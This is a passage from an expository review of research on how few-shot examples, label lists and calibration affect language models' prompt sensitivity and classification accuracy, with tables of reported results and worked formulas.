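Part of the improvement may come from the text after the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues had the models write five tokens, although a multiple-choice answer needs only a letter. An example shows what follows the letter, such as a line break, which would make the remaining tokens more predictable under every template. The index would then fall even if the model's choice of letter changed as often as before.

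In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted right and wrong answers instead and introduced the pairwise score that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* later adopted. If one of twelve prompts produces a wrong answer, the question scores 0.17. They generally call a model robust when its average score is below 0.1.

They tested four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 110 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge with zero, one, three, five and seven examples. Each longer set contained the shorter ones, so that a lucky choice of examples would not distort the comparison. Sensitivity fell in all four models, most sharply with the first example. The larger models became less sensitive as the number of examples grew. This result is compatible with the plateau in the POSIX figures, which come only from small models with at most three examples.

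Examples could lower the pairwise score just by making the model more accurate, because a model that is nearly always right rarely gives different answers to different versions of a prompt. With twelve prompts and 95% accuracy, the score can't be much above 0.1. But on ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even though accuracy barely rose, so something other than better accuracy must have made the answers more consistent there.

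The same link is a reason for caution about a result in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, in which Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants. They found that higher average performance goes with lower variance, and they describe this as a scaling law. At least some of that relationship must arise because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The researchers also say that explicit directions about what to do make prompts more stable, which suggests that a clear instruction can provide some of what examples provide.

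This possibility applies to ProSA too. Its twelve prompts fall into four styles: a plain question, a role for the model to play, an emotional appeal and a requirement about the output. Only the last style is designed to specify what the answer should look like. An example gives the other nine prompts the same information, and that alone would make results across the twelve prompts more similar.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that three other models gave their top answer a higher probability on questions where the wording made little difference. When a model strongly favors one answer, a rewording has to shift the probabilities more to change its choice. This is a correlation measured on prompts without examples, so it doesn't show that examples make a model less sensitive to wording by making it more confident.

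### What remains after two examples

Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) measured sensitivity to prompt format by generating formats from a small grammar of separators, spacing, capitalization and option markers. They reported the spread, which is the gap in average performance between the best and worst formats. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grammar in *When Punctuation Matters* to compare ways of making models less sensitive to format.

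They ran eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Every few-shot prompt contained two examples, always the same two in the same order, since changing the order can itself affect results. The examples followed the format of the query. They gave the models much of what a good prompt should provide, but the format still mattered a great deal. The next table gives results on ten of the tasks, which they also used to test two leading models of the time.

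| Model, with two examples | Accuracy | Standard deviation over formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.3% | 5.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 60.5% | 5.8 points | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 1.0 point | 3.2 points |

A gap of 16 or 19 points is large for formats that differ only in something like a colon in place of a dash. The two leading models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, varied much less on average, though their spread on individual tasks could still reach 8 to 10 points. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive to format.

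A calibration method lowered sensitivity further. Batch calibration estimates the model's standing preference for each label from its average log probability over a batch of *B* inputs, then subtracts it before choosing an answer:

$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_{y}\left[\log p(y\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p(y\mid x_b)\right]$$

Adding batch calibration to the two examples raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced spread on six. Evidently the models were still biased toward some labels despite the examples, at least in some formats. This is a reason to doubt Pecher and colleagues' suggestion that examples and calibration solve the same problem. But batch calibration assumes that the classes are about equally common, and its performance fell more than any other method's when Seleznyov and colleagues made one class account for 90% of the inputs. An office sorting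 a few urgent messages from many routine ones would have this problem.

Fine-tuning the models on data in varied formats raised accuracy considerably but significantly reduced spread on only one of the eight models. Averaging label probabilities over five formats reduced spread on four models and lowered accuracy, sometimes because one bad format skewed the average. Anton Voronov and colleagues, who proposed this averaging in 2024, had noted the same weakness.

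### Where the findings really differ

The lack of a zero-shot condition explains much of the apparent conflict. If an example cut a model's spread from 40 points to 16, the study would report only the 16. For templates built on Sclar's grammar, the POSIX figures show a large fall in sensitivity with the first example in most models, though a good deal of sensitivity remains.

Worst-case measures then make the remainder look bigger. In the table above, the spread is about three times the standard deviation for every model. That is roughly what chance would produce, since ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average. A spread of 16 points and a standard deviation of 5 can therefore describe the same results, and comparing a spread from one study with a standard deviation from another will suggest a disagreement that isn't there. The expected spread also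 grows with the number of formats, to about 3.7 standard deviations with twenty and 5 with a hundred.

The measures can also rank the same models in opposite orders. On MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was over four times as sensitive to paraphrase as the base version (POSIX of 0.831 against 0.189). On ARC with altered templates, the instruction-tuned version was less sensitive (IPS of 1.587 against 1.699). The datasets and prompt changes differ, but the measures also treat confidence differently. Suppose a model gives option A 99% and option B 1%, and a rewording reverses the two. For a one-token answer, the POSIX term is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. If the probabilities instead go from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the term is only 0.4. A count of changed answers would treat both cases alike,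 as one change each.

The kind of change also matters, and these studies changed different parts of the prompt. Pecher and colleagues, like Zhuo and colleagues, reworded the request around a fixed question. Chatterjee and colleagues paraphrased the question itself, and the formatting studies left every content word alone. In the POSIX results on MMLU, punctuation has by far the largest effect, though it might seem the mildest of these changes. Within formatting, the exact change seems to matter less. For nine of ten standard models, Qin and colleagues found doubled colons more disruptive than capital letters, but the difference in IPS was always below 0.1.

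*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, by Liu and Chu, offers a partial explanation for the strength of template changes. On models of up to 4 billion parameters, they found that the template typically influences the model's scores for the next token more than the question does. They also derived a limit on how far a reworded prompt can change the log probability of an answer. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts, then approximately

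$$|\Delta\log p|\le\|\nabla_h\log p(h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

The first factor is how steeply the log probability responds to small changes in the representation, and the second is the distance between the two representations. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that distance grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, so the limit became loose. A loose limit doesn't show that the log probability actually changes much, and the approximation is only reliable when the representations are close together. The more persuasive evidence is that the limit correlates strongly with ProSA's pairwise score, and that forcing the two representations to match at a chosen layer made the models less sensitive.

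Sensitivity also depends on whether the examples share the altered format. They do in both the interaction study and *When Punctuation Matters*, as they would in most people's prompts. The examples then show the model that an odd format goes with ordinary answers, but they also repeat the alteration, so two few-shot prompts differ in more places than two zero-shot prompts would. IPS fell despite this, which makes the result somewhat stronger. If the examples keep a standard format and only the query changes, the prompts share most of their text, but the query no longer matches the pattern before it. Chatterjee and colleagues don't say which arrangement they used for templates, so their figures can't show which is better. Testing both on the same questions would be valuable.

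The evidence conflicts on whether accuracy is more stable when models are scored by comparing label probabilities or by their written answers. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, Gemma-2's accuracy was far less stable under label comparison than when a second model judged its written answers. Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite for all eight of their models. The larger Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across formats of about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with label comparison. Scoring explains part of this, because Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after tidying the text, so an extra phrase could make a correct answer count as wrong, whereas a judge would accept it. It is less clear why label comparison was so much steadier in their tests, since the tasks and templates also differ. Their advice to compare probabilities where possible makes sense for someone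 who would otherwise use strict text matching, but less so for someone who can use a judge.

For commercial models whose label probabilities aren't available, Seleznyov and colleagues tried a majority vote over answers from several formats. This reduced the average spread from 4.5 points to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1, with no loss of accuracy, but it required running each question several times. Both models date from 2025. Newer models may be less sensitive to format, but better performance doesn't guarantee that. On programming problems without examples, Zhuo and colleagues found GPT-4o more accurate than Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (80% against 71%) but about twice as sensitive to the prompt (0.15 against 0.07). On hard problems, GPT-4o often succeeded with some prompts and failed with others, while Llama 3 tended to fail with all of them.

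## What examples do to the probabilities of label words

Examples usually raise the probabilities of the label words a great deal, but this increase doesn't in itself make a model more accurate. Two quantities are at work, and papers often run them together. The probability of a label *c* after a prompt *x* is a product:

$$P(c\mid x)=M(x)\cdot s_c(x)$$

Here *M* is the total probability mass on the answer choices, and *s* is the label's share of *M*. Since *M* is the same for every label, label comparison picks the label with the largest share, however small *M* is.

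Suppose a minimal prompt gives "positive" a probability of 3 in a million and "negative" 1 in a million, and putting a few examples in front raises these to 0.66 and 0.22. The total probability of the two label words rises 220,000-fold, from 0.000004 to 0.88, but "positive" still has 75% of it, so the decision is the same. The rise matters a lot if the model has to write its answer, because a label word is now very likely to come next. A different set of examples might give "positive" 0.22 and "negative" 0.66, which would change the decision to "negative" with the same total of 0.88.

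### When other words take the probability

A low total probability on the label words can still distort the comparison between them if the missing probability belongs to other words for one of the answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model gives "Bathtub" a much higher probability. This leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath", so the option "Puddle" may score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

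Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer *y* by its probability after a short neutral text, such as the word "because" for a question about causes:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity roughly cancels out. With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

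It is less clear that competition between synonyms caused the low scores. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. The original asks which ending is more likely after "The bar closed because". In a reversed version, the ending is always "the bar closed", and the model is scored on which opening makes it more likely, "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so". Synonyms should not affect this comparison because only one ending is scored, so if competition had caused the low scores, plain probability scoring should do better than on the original. It did better for four of the eight models, worse for three and equally well for one. The largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are a little less natural, which may hide a benefit. Alternatively, the division may work mainly by correcting for how common an answer is in general,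 whether or not it has synonyms.

### A limit on the damage

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to bound the effect without listing every synonym. For this they introduced the probability mass on answer choices, *M*. As long as no choice is the beginning of another, everything outside the list, synonyms included, has a total probability of 1 − *M*. If ŷ is the model's top choice and *y*₂ the runner-up, competition therefore cannot have changed the answer when

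$$1-M(x)<P(\hat y\mid x)-P(y_2\mid x)$$

In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.1 for all other answers. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the combined probability of "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, still less than 0.55.

The film review from the start of this section fails the condition under the minimal prompt, where nearly all the probability lies outside the labels and the gap between them is two in a million. With examples it passes, because only 0.12 of the probability lies outside the labels and the gap is 0.44. The examples don't change the answer, but they rule out one way it could have been due merely to the choice of label words.

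The condition is conservative because it treats all the leftover probability as if it belonged to the runner-up, when in practice much of it goes to words unrelated to any of the choices. Competition may therefore not affect an answer that fails the condition. An answer can also meet the condition and still be wrong.

### Showing the choices and adding an example

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured mass and accuracy for six models, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They used three formats: the question alone, the question with the choices written out in a line, and the question with lettered choices, which the model answers with a letter. The lettered prompt also includes an instruction to select the most suitable option, so it is close to an instruction prompt. The examples always had the same format as the query.

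The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, where guessing scores 20%. OPT 30B is a base model from Meta, davinci is the largest of the original GPT-3 models, and text-davinci-003 is a later, instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Model and format | Mass, no examples | Mass, one example | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, question alone | 0.05% | 1.6% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
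| OPT 30B, lettered choices | 74.9% | 97.3% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| davinci, question alone | 0.2% | 4.6% | 58.2% | 63.5% |
| davinci, lettered choices | 63.3% | 98.5% | 34.4% | 48.3% |
| text-davinci-003, question alone | 0.0% | 13.6% | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| text-davinci-003, lettered choices | 99.6% | 99.95% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

With one example that includes the choices, both base models put close to 100% of their probability on the choices. Yet OPT 30B then does no better than guessing, while with the question alone it gets 57.4% right despite putting only 1.6% of its probability on the choices. Showing the choices caused the drop, since the example itself helped slightly or made no difference in both formats. Having to answer with a letter can't be the whole reason, because OPT 30B scored only 35.4% when the choices appeared in a line and it answered in words. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest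 that a bare question suits such models because it is closest to the ordinary text they learned to predict.

Competition from synonyms can't explain these failures. After one lettered example, OPT 30B met the condition on 78% of MMLU questions, so competition could not have changed those answers. Its accuracy was 27%, just above chance.

For text-davinci-003, one example added 8.6 points when the prompt contained only the question, but nothing when the prompt already had lettered choices. Lettered choices with no examples also scored higher than the bare question with eight examples, which scored 77.4%. This fits the idea that examples mostly make up for a missing specification. But davinci gained 14 points from one example in the lettered format, so an example can still help a base model substantially when the prompt already states the task and lists the answers.

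In a test without examples, showing the models MMLU's answer choices but not the question raised the mass from zero to 67% on average, with little effect on accuracy. Adding the question raised the mass by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by 12.

### Label probabilities in the direct test

In multiple-choice tests like these, each question has its own options, so an example shows the format of an answer but rarely the answer itself. In sentiment or topic classification, the examples contain the very words that the model has to choose between, and Wiegreffe and colleagues expected that their effect might be larger there. Pecher and colleagues provide the figures to check this. The first version of their study prints the average probability of each label, and adding these up gives the mass for base LLaMA-3.1:

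| Dataset | Minimal prompts | Minimal prompts with examples | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.025 | 0.277 | 0.526 |
| AG News | 0.0006 | 0.412 | 0.325 |
| MMLU | 0.075 | 0.421 | 0.215 |

Examples multiply the probability mass on label words by about 6 on MMLU, where the question already shows the options, by 11 on SST2, and by roughly 750 on AG News. They raise it more than the instructions do on two of the three datasets.

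A small label probability doesn't by itself show whether the model is guessing. Pecher and colleagues report that label probabilities under minimal prompts often lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They argue that decisions based on such small values are more or less random, which would help explain why rewording a prompt changes the results. Their own accuracy results don't support this. On AG News, the minimal prompts with the lowest label probabilities averaged 0.00002 per label, yet base LLaMA-3.1 classified 65.9% of the items correctly with them, against 25% for guessing. The instruction prompts with the highest label probabilities averaged 0.101, about 5,000 times as much, and scored 65.7%. On MMLU, by contrast, the weaker minimal prompts averaged 0.00024 per label and scored no better than chance.

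The balance between the labels is more informative. The next table shows it for SST2 with minimal prompts, using ratios calculated from the same printed averages.

| Model | Mass, without and with examples | Ratio of "positive" to "negative" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, instruction-tuned | 0.012 → 0.341 | 1.8 → 1.0 | 84.8% → 95.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | 0.025 → 0.277 | 3.0 → 1.4 | 69.2% → 75.1% |
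| LLaMA-3.2, base | 0.008 → 0.160 | 1.2 → 2.3 | 82.6% → 56.6% |

The mass rises at least 11-fold in all three models. Accuracy improves in the two models where the labels become more evenly balanced and collapses in the third, where they become less balanced. SST2 has about as many positive as negative sentences, so strongly favouring either label is bound to cause errors. This supports the suspicion that the examples pushed base LLaMA-3.2 towards "positive". But three models are not many, and we can't tell from a ratio of averages how often a model chose each label.

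Examples seem to have much less effect when they are added to an instruction prompt. In the revised version, Pecher and colleagues found no significant change in label probabilities (*p* = 0.589). If examples had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 59% of the time. The test therefore didn't detect an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. Missing examples may also explain the result. In the first version, the instruction prompts for SST2 and AG News probably contained no examples, and if the revised version reuses those runs, the test largely compares a condition with itself. On MMLU, where the examples evidently were present, the mass under instruction prompts rose from 0.021 to 0.065 in base LLaMA-3.2 and from 0.047 to 0.264 in base LLaMA-2. Lettered examples also produced large increases in OPT 30B and davinci, so examples probably have some effect,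 at least in base models.

### What a correlation across prompts can show

Pecher and colleagues also found that prompts with higher label probabilities tend to be more accurate. The correlation is 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with label probability, about 57%, 28% and 11%. In the paper's first version, they split the prompts by label probability, and the group with higher probabilities was more accurate in all 18 comparisons.

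Measuring label probabilities takes only unlabelled text, so someone with ten candidate prompts and no labelled examples could discard the prompts that give the label words almost no probability. This rule would work fairly well for LLaMA-3.1 but poorly for LLaMA-2.

The correlation does not show that raising the probabilities makes a model more accurate. A prompt that ends in "Answer:" may both call for a label and make the question clearer, so the probabilities and accuracy could rise together without either causing the other. A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the effect of adding examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated rank correlations between mass and accuracy over all their formats and numbers of examples, and found −0.91 for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA. But in the question-only format, each step from zero to eight examples raised the mass, from 0.05% to 8.7% overall,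 while accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.0% without falling at any step. The correlation is negative because OPT 30B is least accurate with the formats that produce the most mass. For Flan-T5, which benefits from seeing the choices, the correlation was 1.00 on all three datasets.

### Calibration and the three label biases

If accuracy depends on how the model divides probability among the label words, it should be possible to correct that division directly. Zhao and colleagues do this with contextual calibration. They keep the prompt and its examples but replace the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each label an equal share, but after one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

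The correction takes the vector **p** of label probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, and applies

$$\mathbf{q}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{W}=\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1},\quad \mathbf{b}=\mathbf{0}$$

where **p** with the subscript "cf" holds the label probabilities for the content-free text. In other words, it divides each label's probability by what that label gets when there is nothing to judge. Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the effect is simply to move the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For another of their prompts, the best threshold was 68%, and with it the model classified 94% of the validation set correctly. The model could evidently tell the reviews apart, and the default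 threshold had concealed this.

Zhao and colleagues trace the imbalance to three biases:

- **Majority label bias** favours labels that are frequent among the examples. With a single example, the model often just repeats its label. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, a small GPT-3 fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. Calibration raised the latter figure to 61.6%.
- **Recency bias** favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the model answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time.
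- **Common token bias** favours words that were frequent in the training text. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, where the two classes are equally common.

Only common token bias can affect a prompt without examples. The other two biases come from the examples, so adding examples can increase the bias that calibration has to correct.

Holtzman and colleagues use almost the same division, but they leave the examples out of the neutral text even when the query includes them. Their method can therefore correct for some words being more common than others, but not for the biases that examples introduce. When Wiegreffe and colleagues applied it to text-davinci-003 on MMLU with one lettered example, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.9%.

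### What calibration adds to examples

Pecher and colleagues infer from the small benefit of combining calibration and examples that the two solve the same problem. If so, calibration should also work well by itself, but add little once the prompt includes examples. The table gives accuracy under all four conditions. The GPT-3 figures are from Zhao and colleagues, who used the 175-billion-parameter model with four examples, and the LLaMA-2 figures are from the first version of Pecher and colleagues' study. The task in TREC is to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for.

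| Model and dataset | Neither | Calibration | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, AG News | 43.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-3, TREC | 47.4% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3, SST2 | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| LLaMA-2 base, AG News, minimal prompts | 60.5% | 45.9% | 76.8% | 76.8% |

On TREC, calibration adds 10.0 points and examples add 12.8. Together they add 22.3, nearly the sum of the two, so they were solving different problems on that dataset. The results for AG News with GPT-3 are similar. On SST2, calibration adds less than a point when examples are already in the prompt, but accuracy was already above 93%, which left little room for improvement.

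The LLaMA-2 row fits the claim that combining calibration with examples adds little benefit. But it contradicts the explanation that both fix the same problem, because calibration alone lowered accuracy by more than 14 points.

One reason the results differ may be the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues drew theirs at random without balancing the labels, which can cause majority label bias. Pecher and colleagues used two examples of every class, which removes that bias before calibration. If this is the explanation, balanced examples make calibration less necessary, and Pecher and colleagues' finding may not hold when most examples are of one class.

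The estimate of the bias may also have been poor. Pecher and colleagues used a blank text, which was only the best on average of the options they tried. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SST2 with one example and got 66.5% without calibration, 72.9% with an empty text and 79.0% when they averaged over three content-free texts. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own inputs instead, because a model's bias may depend on the kind of text it reads. *Batch Calibration* (2023), which proposed the method that Seleznyov and colleagues found helpful on top of two examples, reports that both kinds of estimate can go wrong when each input has more than one sentence. A weak result from one kind of calibration is therefore not good evidence that examples have left no bias to correct.

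However good the estimate, calibration only rescales the shares. It doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so it can't make a model write "positive" instead of "a very good film". Examples can do that, which is why they raised the accuracy of written answers under minimal prompts. With two labels, calibration changes only the threshold for choosing between them, so a review with a larger share for "positive" than another review will still have the larger share after calibration.

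Accuracy alone can't show whether examples improve that ordering or only shift the threshold, as calibration does. A better measure would be the fraction of pairs, each with one positive and one negative review, in which the model gives "positive" a larger share for the positive review. Calibration on a fixed prompt can't change this fraction, so if adding examples raises it, they have improved the ordering.

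## Experiments that corrupt or replace the examples

A worked example gives a model a text of the relevant kind, a label word, a layout that joins the two, and the pairing of that text with that label. To find out which of these matter, researchers corrupt one, keep the others, and measure how much of the gain over a zero-shot prompt remains. Researchers have since used the same method in medicine by shuffling the outcomes in patient data.

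### Scrambled labels, random words and unrelated texts

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 examples. They ran most of the models on 26 datasets and the two largest on six. They scored each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

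| Examples used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts, labels drawn at random from the permitted set | Correct examples | 0–5 points lower (on average 2.6 for classification, 1.7 for multiple choice) |
| Real texts, random English words as labels | Real texts, random permitted labels | 5–16 points lower with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Unrelated sentences, random permitted labels | Real texts, random permitted labels | 3–16 points lower in most set-ups |
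| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | No examples | About the same, or worse |

With the direct method, then, the choice of label words matters a good deal, but which text each one follows matters much less. Min and colleagues conclude that the models already associate a positive review with the word "positive", and that the examples prompt them to use this knowledge. They suspect that instructions do the same, but didn't test this. Their zero-shot prompts were minimal by default, so the gains that remained after scrambling were mostly gains over an underspecified prompt.

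The average loss is small, but some individual losses are large. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. In other cases there was little to lose, because several models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, built their reply on this variation. For each dataset they changed the share *s* of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy *y*. They also calculated how much of the examples' benefit disappears with random labels, and called this the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER):

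$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s,\qquad \text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% without examples, 80% with correct ones and 74% with random labels. Random labels lose 6 of the 30 points gained from correct examples, so the GLER is 0.2 and the model keeps four fifths of the benefit. With direct scoring on 17 datasets, the average slope *β*₁ was as high as 0.309, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower the score by about 31 points. The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Where the slope was under 0.1, the models generally had trouble with the task even with correct labels.

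The steepest slope came from a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and wrong labels. This probably overstates how much the model learned from the labels, because the dataset's classes are very unequal in size. A model that just repeats the most common label in its examples would score high with correct labels and very low with reversed ones. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the examples for their unequal datasets, the average slope was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for the other, so label bias doesn't fully explain the slopes.

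They also found that correct labels mattered less when the prompt described the task in more detail, and that the added detail did not reduce accuracy. When the prompt doesn't describe the task, a model has to infer it from the examples alone, so mistakes in them reduce accuracy more.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Unlike those two studies, *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked at what models wrote when they had no examples. It tested four instruction-tuned models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The nine classification datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, news topics, types of question, paraphrase, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The few-shot prompts each had five randomly drawn examples.

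Their zero-shot prompt names the task but not the labels, as in "Please perform Sentiment Classification task." They sorted the replies into three groups:

- **Outside the label space:** the model answers "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed, or files a news story under "Politics" when that isn't one of the four topics.
- **Inside the label space but in the wrong format:** the model writes "No Entailment", and the search doesn't recognise it as "non-entailment".
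- **Valid:** the search finds a permitted label, which may be right or wrong.

Call these groups *O*, *F* and *V*. Long and colleagues then compared each item's reply with and without examples. Let *R* with the subscript *O→V* be the number of items that moved from *O* to *V* and are now right, and *R* with the subscript *V→O* the number that were right and moved out. For items that are valid both times, *n* counts those that changed between wrong and right. With *N* items in total, the parts of the gain are:

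$$\text{label space}=\frac{R_{O\to V}-R_{V\to O}}{N}$$

$$\text{format}=\frac{R_{F\to V}-R_{V\to F}}{N}$$

$$\text{discrimination}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}-n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 items, 20 replies given without examples fall outside the label space, 10 have the wrong format, and 70 are valid. Of the valid replies, 50 are right, so accuracy is 50%. With examples, the 20 replies outside the label space all become valid and 14 of them are right. The 10 wrongly formatted replies also become valid, and 8 of them are right. Of the 70 replies that were already valid, one that was right now falls outside the label space, 6 change from wrong to right, and 5 change from right to wrong.

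The label space part is (14 − 1) ÷ 100, or 13 points. Format adds 8 points, and discrimination adds 6 − 5 = 1 point. Accuracy rises by 22 points to 72%. The parts always add up to the change in accuracy, because only a valid answer can be right.

The real averages look much like the invented ones. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
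| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Discrimination was also unstable. For ChatGPT, it ranged from +9.5 points on both paraphrase datasets to −16.6 on one hate-speech dataset. The examples changed many answers, but about as many for the worse as for the better. Among ChatGPT's valid answers, 13.1% went from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong.

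The formulas can understate discrimination because they measure it only on items that were valid both times. In the invented case, all 14 right answers from the first group count towards label space, even if the model learned something about those items from the examples. The most extreme real case is Mistral on TREC, the dataset of question types. Without examples, only 9.4% of its answers were valid and 6.0% were right. Discrimination could therefore add at most 3.4 points, whatever the model learned, while the formulas attributed 57 points to label space.

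The published parts also don't always sum to the total gain. On MRPC, one of the paraphrase datasets, examples raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 35.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 36.3 points before rounding, but the parts for label space, format and discrimination sum to only 18.6. Since 88.2% of ChatGPT's answers were already valid without examples, label space and format together can't have accounted for more than 11.8 points. If the accuracies are right, discrimination accounted for most of the gain, at least 24.5 points.

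The "discrimination" in this apparent exception probably came from asking a clearer question. When Long and colleagues listed the two permitted labels and gave no examples, ChatGPT scored 72.6%, and a list of two labels can't teach a model anything about paraphrases. Scoring errors may also explain part of it. Without the list, only 40% of ChatGPT's valid answers were right, which is worse than chance, and the search may have misclassified some of its long replies.

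### Examples against a list of labels

Long and colleagues made the same comparison on all nine datasets. Their detailed instruction adds a sentence such as "Please assign a label from" followed by the permitted labels. The next table shows average accuracy. Llama 2's averages exclude hate speech because the model's safety training kept it from giving meaningful answers.

| Model | Bare prompt | Labels listed | Five examples | Both |
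|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5% | 73.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral | 64.0% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 | 57.1% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 74.8% |

Examples raise accuracy by 9 to 18 points over the bare prompt (*M*ₖ − *M*₀). In three of the four models, listing the labels instead raises accuracy by the same amount, to within a point. Adding examples to the list (*I*ₖ − *I*₀) then changes accuracy in those models by −0.2, +0.7 and +3.1 points.

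This result is the most direct evidence that examples mainly repair a missing specification. The list contains only the names of the permitted answers, yet for these models it provides nearly the whole benefit of five labelled examples. The result is also better evidence than the first version of Pecher and colleagues' study, where the instruction prompts for two datasets probably lacked their examples. Here the examples were clearly present, because adding them to the list changes scores on individual datasets by several points.

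Llama 2 is the exception, with a further gain of 11.6 points, but much of that gain has the same source. Only 86.9% of its answers were valid with the list alone, compared with 98.3% when it also had the examples. If its accuracy on valid answers had stayed the same, the additional valid answers would account for about 8 of the 11.6 points. Llama 2 evidently didn't follow the list reliably until it was also given examples.

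However, a list of labels doesn't fully specify the task. The six question types in TREC include "entity" and "description and abstract concept", and these names don't make clear which questions belong to each type. On this dataset, adding examples to the list raised accuracy by 7.7 points for ChatGPT and by 23 for Llama 2. On film reviews, where the labels "positive" and "negative" are clear, adding examples raised it by at most 4 points. A sentence defining each question type might have helped as much as the examples did, but Long and colleagues didn't try one.

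More recent results suggest larger gains from adding examples to an instruction. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) used prompts that state the task and name the labels, such as "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG." Adding eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over eight datasets from 69.5% to 79.3%. Krishna Kumar excluded unrecognisable answers from the accuracy figures, so better formatting can't explain the rise.

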